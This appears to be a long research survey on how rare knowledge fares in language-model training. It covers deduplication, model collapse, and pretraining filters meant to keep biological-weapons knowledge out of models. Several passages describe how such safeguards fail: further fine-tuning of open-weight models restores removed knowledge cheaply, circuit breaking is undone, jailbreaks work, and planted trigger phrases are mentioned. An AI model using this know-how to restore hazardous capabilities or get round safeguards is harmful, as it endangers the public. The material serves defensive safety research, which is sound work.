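Developers remove duplicate text from training data because repetition wastes computation and makes models more likely to reproduce the text word for word. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that deduplication made models generate memorized text about ten times less often. But models may need repetition to learn a rare fact. If the only page about a village appears on 50 websites, removing the duplicates reduces the appearances of its facts from 50 to one.

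The last two deduplication steps in *CuraWeb* cut the number of documents by a factor of 3.6. If a developer still trains on as many tokens as before, each remaining page of average length appears about 3.6 times as often. A page that had no copies is therefore seen more often, a page with three or four versions about as often as before, and a page with 50 versions less than a tenth as often. Identical copies teach a fact less well than independent descriptions, so the model loses less knowledge than the drop in exposures suggests.

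Deduplication by meaning can also delete distinct specialist pages, because they share a lot of vocabulary. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check pairs of pages that software had scored as nearly identical. Among pairs with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.96, just above a common cutoff for deletion, 54.5% were not real duplicates. When the researchers instead added up points from several matches before deleting a page, the error rate in this range fell to 29.7%.

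### Training on text from other models

Training on model-generated text can also reduce rare material. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare content disappeared first. They called this model collapse.

Random sampling alone can eliminate rare facts. Suppose a perfect model generates a new corpus as large as its training corpus, in which each fact appears as often on average as before. A fact that appeared once in the training corpus has a chance of about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of not appearing in the new one. If the next model trains only on the new corpus, that fact is permanently lost.

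| Mentions in the original corpus | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

Real models probably lose rare facts faster. They do not learn every rare fact to begin with, and Badhe and colleagues point out that standard text generation methods exclude the least probable tokens, which may include the correct answer to a question about a rare fact.

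Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add generated text to real text instead of replacing it. In their experiments, keeping the real data prevented collapse. Keeping the real data also keeps any rare page in it, but a model still may not learn from that page. If a developer adds nine generated documents for every real one, and none of them mentions a rare fact, that fact's share of the corpus falls to a tenth of what it was. Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that such dilution can stop a small model from learning the fact.

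Later work favours generating text from real documents. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite pages that a quality filter would discard. Adding the rewritten pages to high-quality ones raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 to 2.5 points, depending on model size. This suggests that generated text does not necessarily make models worse overall, but average scores cannot show whether the rewritten pages kept their rare details.

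### Remedies and what they gain

The easiest remedy is to use more than one definition of quality. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on academic tests, while DCLM gave better results on common-sense tests. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better corpus on most of these tests. Varshney and colleagues searched the rejected tiers for pages that were educational, required reasoning and would not go out of date. Pages chosen this way from well below the usual cutoff lowered the loss on two coding tests by 11% to 12% compared with the top tier. These filters recover useful pages but discard local and time-sensitive ones, which often contain rare facts.

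Diversity-aware sampling favours pages on less common subjects. Li and colleagues sorted pages into about 49,000 clusters and scored each page 60% on quality and 40% on diversity. Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks when trained on the resulting corpus, CuraWeb, and 46.3% when trained on DCLM. Sampling by this score also beat random sampling, but random sampling ignores both quality and diversity, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from diversity.

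The topic measurements also make diversity an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. Across 26 broad topics, FineWeb-Edu was as varied as a corpus split evenly among about 13 topics, while CuraWeb and DCLM were both as varied as one split among about 20. These topics are too broad to show how many rare facts each corpus contains.

Upweighting, or showing a model chosen material more often, directly addresses the shortage of exposures. Raising a subject from 0.01% to 0.1% of a corpus gives it ten times the exposures and takes less than 0.1% from everything else. The effect on the model's other knowledge can be larger than that small change suggests. *PretrainRL* (2026) reports that extra training on rare facts strengthened the model's knowledge of them but risked suppressing other knowledge.

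Rewriting a document in many forms adds exposures without repeating the same words. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) turned about 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million tokens of text about the people and ideas in them. Further training on this text raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on questions about the books and articles from about 39% to 56%, while training on the originals did not help. Shorter versions can work too, as Gu and colleagues showed with compressed biographies.

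These methods work best for a small, chosen part of the tail. If rare material makes up half of a corpus, a developer cannot increase all of it to ten times its original share, so someone has to decide which rare facts are worth the space.

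## What happens to dangerous capabilities when their source documents are removed?

Developers can also filter training data to keep rare knowledge out of a model. A model that never trained on documents about biological weapons may be less useful to someone who wants to build such a weapon. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, these filters lowered models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge but barely changed their other scores. However, someone with the model's parameters and the deleted material can restore most of the lost knowledge for less than $100 of computing.

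### Why hazardous expertise might be rare

The *forget domain* is the subject matter a developer wants a model not to know, and the *retain domain* is everything it should still know. Filtering training data works best when knowledge of the forget domain depends on a small set of documents that the model doesn't need for the retain domain.

Hazardous expertise may depend on relatively few documents. Millions of pages explain basic biology and chemistry, but mainly specialists write about the details that matter for weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents. A model could not easily work out such knowledge from other text. As examples of the material they wanted models not to learn, they used 24,453 biology papers containing about 150 million tokens, equal to 0.03% of the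 550 billion tokens on which they trained each model.

However, the two domains may be hard to separate. *Dual-use* knowledge has both good and bad uses. For example, the same virology can help someone develop a vaccine or plan an attack. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so a keyword search cannot distinguish them.

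Researchers can't safely test whether a model would help someone cause a disaster, so they test related knowledge instead. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote its biology questions to cover knowledge that is relevant to biological threats but harmless in itself. Guiding someone through a real project would also take planning, practical skill and the use of tools, so a high score does not show that a model could do it. A low score suggests only that the model lacks some of the background.

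The questions are also flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. In the first, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In the second, they used 1,076 questions and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer when it couldn't see the other choices.

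### Training a model without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers in the forget domain, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. The second uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to delete. Building the filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

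The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that contains at least two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Hazard questions, choices shown | Hazard questions, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
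|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Two stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, all the filtered models fell to about the level of guessing. With the choices shown, the strong filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The rest of that advantage may come from general biology that the filter left in place or from remaining clues in the answers.

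The general scores hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%, and the average of the four tests by half a point. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from a test of predicting a passage's final word, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. As with quality filters, these averages may hide the loss of rare harmless facts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard benchmarks may miss some effects of deleting so much text.

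The researchers also had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the results into mid-training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

These results concern knowledge and may not apply to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues contrast them with work by Maini and colleagues, who found that models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. A model can be abusive or attempt a forbidden request without precise facts, and it may need some exposure to harmful text to recognize what it should refuse.

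### How much of the deleted text mattered

The strong filter deleted about 8% of the documents, so the experiment does not show that just a few documents contain the hazardous knowledge. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as the 24,453 papers contained.

*Filter sensitivity* is the fraction of targeted documents that a filter catches, and *filter precision* is the fraction of removed documents that were targets. On a test set of scientific papers, the list of terms had a sensitivity of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test set also included web pages.

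Precision on the real corpus was probably much lower, since both test sets contained an unusually large share of targets. To train the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model label about 75,000 web documents that contained the listed terms, and it classified only 11% as being in the forget domain. If that sample was representative, real targets made up about 1% of the corpus, and the other 7% or so that contained the terms was mostly harmless.

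The two-stage results also suggest that much of the deletion was unnecessary. In mid-training, the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the list of terms would have removed, yet the average score on the two sets of hazard questions rose only from 29.9% to 30.4%. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with a more selective classifier, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, but they left it out of their main comparisons. Testing it would show whether the broader deletion was useful. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents also reduces unnecessary deletion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this did less harm to the model's other abilities.

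Even 1% of 500 billion tokens is 5 billion, about 12,000 times as much text as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a trigger phrase. Most of the 5 billion tokens probably repeat the same background. To find out whether a much smaller core matters most, researchers would need to delete only that core from one corpus and only the surrounding material from another.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

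In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with a different filter that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

At the highlighted filtering threshold, a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others.

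This supports O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a filter can selectively reduce hazardous knowledge, but the filtered model kept two thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise answer most of the questions correctly.

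Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy in tests was a poor guide to how well it worked as a filter. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a small fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate. When they combined this model with a prompted classifier in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the test.

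### Removing viral proteins

The forget domain is easier to define for proteins than for text. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to fill in the ones researchers hide. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so researchers can remove a whole group of viruses without judging what a document is about.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported training protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed four sets of sequences, each containing the next, from the training data.

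| Sequences removed | Number | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,000 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 435,000 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | 131,000 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 56,000 | 0.11% |

Models trained without the viral proteins became worse at predicting hidden amino acids in new viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the corpus. The broadest removed 42 times as many sequences, but for models with 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did.

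A single family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss for the largest model trained without viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. Yet retroviruses made up just 3% of the removed viral sequences, or about 0.03% of the whole corpus. This is much closer to a rare core than anything in the language-model experiments.

The choice of test sequences exaggerates the concentration, though. Maiwald and colleagues sampled separately from each group of viruses, so retroviruses made up at least 18% of the viral test sequences. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses better than any other viral family, so their performance on retroviruses had the furthest to fall. The result shows that the models' ability was concentrated in retroviruses, but other viruses may be more dangerous.

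In a second test, models had to predict which mutations impair a protein. Maiwald and colleagues compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. For the largest model, removing the viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 viral datasets by 0.124. The six retrovirus datasets accounted for about half of the total decline, and retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline.

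Larger models lost more when viral proteins were removed from their training data. From the smallest to the largest size, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of the normal gain on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on other proteins (96% to 103%). This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from rare material, because a model that could barely learn the viral proteins would lose little from their removal.

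Filtering one group of viruses had little effect on the others. In the 650-million-parameter models, the loss rose mainly for families with no sequences left in the corpus, so related families were a poor substitute for direct examples. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, with less than a third as many steps as the original models of this design. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have increased it.

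### What it costs to undo a filter

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and train it further, so a safeguard on such a model must also survive that training. The safeguard's *durability* is the amount of further training needed to bring back the removed knowledge.

Filtering is far more durable than the safeguards developers usually add after training. O'Brien and colleagues report that these safeguards fail within several hundred steps of further training, and often sooner. Their filtered models resisted training on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long.

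The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it encounters hazardous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. This suggests that circuit breaking mostly hides knowledge, while filtering prevents a model from acquiring it. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

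Filtering is still cheap to undo in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs would cost about 50 dollars in computing. Restoring the lost performance of their own largest protein model cost between 47 and 79 dollars. Both estimates assume that the person undoing the filtering already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

The amount of further training needed to recover a capability also depends on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and removed the most medical 20% of a web corpus. They then measured how much additional training on medical papers a model trained on the filtered corpus needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

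| Study | Largest model tested | Measure of recovery | Further training | Share of the original training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazard questions | Up to 305 million tokens | Up to 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25% to 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Loss on medical text | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |

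Loss on medical text probably falls quickly as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of the papers, well before it learns many of their facts. The figure of 0.1 million tokens therefore does not mean that a model can relearn medicine from a few dozen papers. Researchers should compare durability figures only when they come from the same test.

It is uncertain whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. For the protein models, recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) at the two smallest sizes and between 14 and 24 at the largest. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering stayed roughly constant from 113 million to 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, that number rose about twentyfold when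 they also took regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. These steps added little to the loss on general text but did some further damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

Filtering is therefore the stronger safeguard, but because computing is so cheap for open-weight models of these sizes, its protection depends on how hard the data is to obtain. Most protein sequences are in public databases, so they are easy to obtain, but text may be harder. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate is rough, since part of the $200,000 went to writing questions and nobody has measured how good the data would need to be. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents their filter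 removed.

When a model is available only through a company's website or software, ordinary users can't retrain it freely, so low durability matters mainly if someone steals the parameters. Filtering can still help against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, because a jailbreak can't extract a fact the model never learned.

### When the information is in the prompt

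A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, as Kandpal and colleagues' models did with ordinary rare facts.

Circuit breaking was better at this task because it disrupted the models' handling of hazardous text regardless of its source. Combining it with filtering also made models more resistant to prompts that included sample questions and answers. But no combination held up when models were both trained further and given a passage.

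O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little risk in such cases, because a person who can search for the passage could read it without the model. This seems right when one abstract answers the question, but less convincing for a long project, in which a model could find dozens of papers, explain them to a beginner and connect their results. The experiment tested only short questions about single abstracts, so it does not show how much a filtered model could help with such a project.

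Filtering protects less as more models get access to search tools. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could take advantage of this by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get help with the relevant papers, while the general public would use the same model without access to them.

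### What developers do

Most developers describe their training data only in general terms, so it is hard to say which were filtering it by topic at the end of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

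The clearest example from a large company is gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Citing safety, OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters built for GPT-4o, one of its closed models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Halving how often a model sees a fact is a mild measure, which would mainly affect facts the model would otherwise only just have learned.

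OpenAI has given less detail about its closed models. For GPT-5, it said it used safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, out of the training data. The training-data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information but doesn't mention filtering out hazardous subjects. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and adds that the company screens for illegal content. It is unclear from these statements whether OpenAI filters out weapons-related knowledge.

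In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic explains that it looked beyond filtering, which it calls "a blunt instrument", because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted to offer one version to vetted virology laboratories and another to everyone else would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale.

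Anthropic researchers and the company AE Studio tested a model with a removable group of neurons for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on text about virology, only the virology neurons change, and the developer can later delete them. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the lost knowledge was about as hard to restore. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how they performed on real tasks, and Anthropic had not used the method in any production model. Anthropic also says that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either filtering or deleting neurons to separate them.

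Developers of specialised biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect complex organisms, and that the training data of ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. They also list Meta's Llama 3 (2024) and Google's Gemma 3 (2025) among general models whose developers filtered dual-use information.

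Some developers still filter only broader categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content, sensitive personal data and duplicates from the pretraining corpus. The developers plan to add filters for individual harms later.

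## How complete must a filter be?

Every filter misses some of its targets. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 100,000 on a hazardous subject. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 1,000 in the corpus, and one that catches 99.9% leaves 100. Whether either filter is good enough depends on how much a model can learn from the remaining documents and how much it can work out from harmless text.

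### Missed targets and mistaken removals

Suppose the filter also removes 1% of the harmless documents. It then removes about ten million harmless documents along with 99,000 targets, so its precision is just under 1%. For half of the removed documents to be targets, the filter could remove only about one in 10,000 harmless documents.

Wrongly deleting ten million documents would barely affect a model if they were a random 1% of the corpus. But a filter makes most of its mistakes on documents that resemble its targets. If the corpus had 20 million documents on ordinary microbiology and medicine, and all the mistakes were among them, the filter would delete half of them.

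Developers can lower a filter's threshold to catch more targets, at the price of more mistakes. To decide how far to go, they need to know $k$, the largest number of leftovers that still leaves the model without the capability. With $T$ targets in the corpus, the required sensitivity is

$$s \geq 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

| Leftovers a developer can tolerate | Sensitivity needed with 100,000 targets | Sensitivity needed with 1 million targets |
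|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Filters have to keep improving as corpora grow if models learn from a fixed number of examples, because $k$ stays the same. If models instead need a fixed share of the corpus, $k$ grows with it, and the same sensitivity is still enough.

### What the leftovers can teach

The documents a filter misses on a real subject are spread over many facts, so Souly and colleagues' 250 trigger documents are not a good basis for choosing $k$. Setting $k = 250$ would require a sensitivity of at least 99.75% with 100,000 targets.

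For example, suppose the 100,000 targets make two million statements about 10,000 facts, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. If the filter misses documents at random, these facts remain:

| Filter sensitivity | Statements left | Facts with at least 10 mentions | Facts with at least 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,043 |
| 99% | 20,000 | 204 | 20 |
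| 99.9% | 2,000 | 20 | 2 |

After 99% filtering, a model that needs 10 to 100 exposures per fact, like Lu and Zhang's, would learn only the 20 to 200 best-known of the 10,000 facts. A capability that depends on obscure details would probably disappear, while one that needs only a few dozen well-known facts might survive.

O'Brien and colleagues' results also suggest that a filter can miss much more text than the trigger experiments imply and still keep a model from learning the hazardous material. In a test, their list of terms missed 2% of the relevant papers. If it also missed 2% of the roughly 5 billion target tokens, about 100 million tokens of hazardous text remained, more than 200 times as much as the 250 trigger documents contained. The model still scored no better than guessing on the stricter set of questions.

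Historical language models also test how well filtering works, because their developers try to exclude everything written after a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text. Its developers used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases. The model could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

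These leaks were rare. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked the talkie model about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. It gave the right year and some other correct information for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for almost none of the 1,025 later ones. When they didn't require the right year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. A filter can apparently remove nearly everything about a period and still leave traces of its most famous events, as we would expect from the Zipf example.

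However, real filters don't miss documents at random. Luo and colleagues also trained a model with a 1913 cutoff and traced two of its leaks to a single flaw in the library records. For journals and other series, the recorded date could be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. A filter for hazardous text might likewise miss every document that uses an unusual name for a substance, including all copies of the same page. Its average sensitivity could then be 99% even if it caught none of the documents containing certain facts.

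### Filtering words instead of documents

Some hazardous text is also hard to remove because it sits inside documents that are mostly about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as related knowledge the model should keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

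The corpus shows why the unit of filtering matters. About 77% of its documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier labelled just 18% as medical, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering whole documents therefore deleted a lot of harmless text and left medical passages scattered through the rest.

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model can read a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model can't read it either. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for filtering whole documents and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.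 Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The larger figure, 7,000-fold, is probably imprecise because it seems to depend on extending a curve beyond the data. The computation for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so a 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to a model of about 22 million parameters, smaller than any in the main series. But question-answering tests also favoured token filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they answered health questions from the public correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

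Some of the difference could be because the two filters removed different amounts of text. To check this, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. At any given level of medical performance, token filtering harmed the prediction of biology papers less. It still slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but not on other subjects.

Knowing less about medicine did not make the models harder to control. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests.

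### When the labels are wrong

The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Some of these disagreements may not be classifier errors, because the reference labels came from another language model's internal activity and contained mistakes. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a growing share of the classifier's labels and trained new models. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

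Random flips leave single medical words all over the corpus, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss whole passages of an unfamiliar kind. A model may learn more from a passage than from the same number of isolated words, so the experiment can't show exactly how damaging a real classifier's mistakes would be.

Lowering the classifier's threshold can compensate for poor labels. This also removes more harmless text, but usually a smaller fraction of it than of the medical text. In the experiments, lower thresholds removed medical ability more thoroughly but also reduced some ability in other subjects. Larger models lost less of that other ability because they could learn those subjects from the remaining text. This approach suits a developer with plenty of computing power and a corpus that covers the subjects to be kept well. It would work badly for a rare harmless specialty whose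 documents all resemble the text being removed.

Token classifiers also don't need labels for individual tokens. When the researchers trained one on labels for whole sentences or documents, it filtered almost as well. A developer could therefore ask experts to label documents, which is much easier than labeling every word.

How well a filter works depends on when filtering starts as well as on the filter's accuracy. When the researchers began filtering only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer who discovers a flaw in the filter halfway through training therefore cannot fully fix the problem by cleaning the remaining data.

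### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach accepts that labels will be incomplete and tries to control where a model stores what it learns. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name gradient routing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. Training then depends on the label:

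1. Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved parameters.
2. Text that is confidently labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
3. Unlabelled text passes through the whole model and can change any parameter.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

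The method can tolerate missed documents because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialize in a subject, the model uses that part to process unlabelled text on the subject, so training on the text mostly changes that part. Deleting it then removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled documents.

Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Labels that caught 80% of the Spanish therefore worked about as well as a filter that caught 99.87%. Leakage, measured as the equivalent number of Spanish tokens divided by the number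 of unlabelled ones, stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was also lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

Spanish is unusually easy to confine because most of its words do not occur in English. The experiment also made confinement easier by putting every missed Spanish story in the unlabelled group, where absorption could work. If a classifier had confidently labelled some of those stories as harmless, they would have trained only the permanent part of the model.

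The second experiment used a harder subject and a real classifier. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match its performance. Negative numbers mean the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
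|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and the three related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology, probably because it also removed some of the biology in articles on other subjects. It damaged related subjects much more than the narrow filter did, and it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge. The filtered models improved at general knowledge because they used the same amount of computation on fewer subjects. Masking therefore makes most sense when a developer expects to miss many targets. In the Spanish experiments, its advantage over filtering was particularly large when 40% to 80% of the targets were labeled, and it disappeared when all of them were.

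Anthropic and AE Studio's removable groups of neurons, or modules, use the same principle. In the main experiments of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), text on a subject also changed the shared parameters half of the time, which helps the complete model learn the subject but weakens the separation. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so that the shared parameters learn to work with or without it.

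The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialist subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, each about 0.25% of the data. When only half the training data had labels, the model without its specialist modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as general, the figure was 85%. Some of that 60% reflects general skill with English and scientific prose, so it doesn't mean the model kept 60% of its knowledge of virology.

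With complete labels, the modular model was nearly as good on general text as an ordinary one. Roland and colleagues say they have not directly confirmed that absorption explains their result with missing labels. It is also uncertain whether a module would specialize in something as rare as the 100,000 documents in a billion, 25 times rarer than the subjects they studied.

### Rebuilding knowledge from hints

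Even a filter that caught every target could fail if a model could infer the removed information from the rest of the corpus. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer information that no single training example contained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to others, such as Paris, that were identified only by labels like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal the answer. When asked afterwards which city a label stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

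The model could not look back at the distances or reason step by step when it answered, so it had apparently combined the evidence during training. In another task, models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write out its definition. In a third, models trained on individual coin flips, and the probabilities they gave correctly distinguished a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time for 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5. Telling those coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

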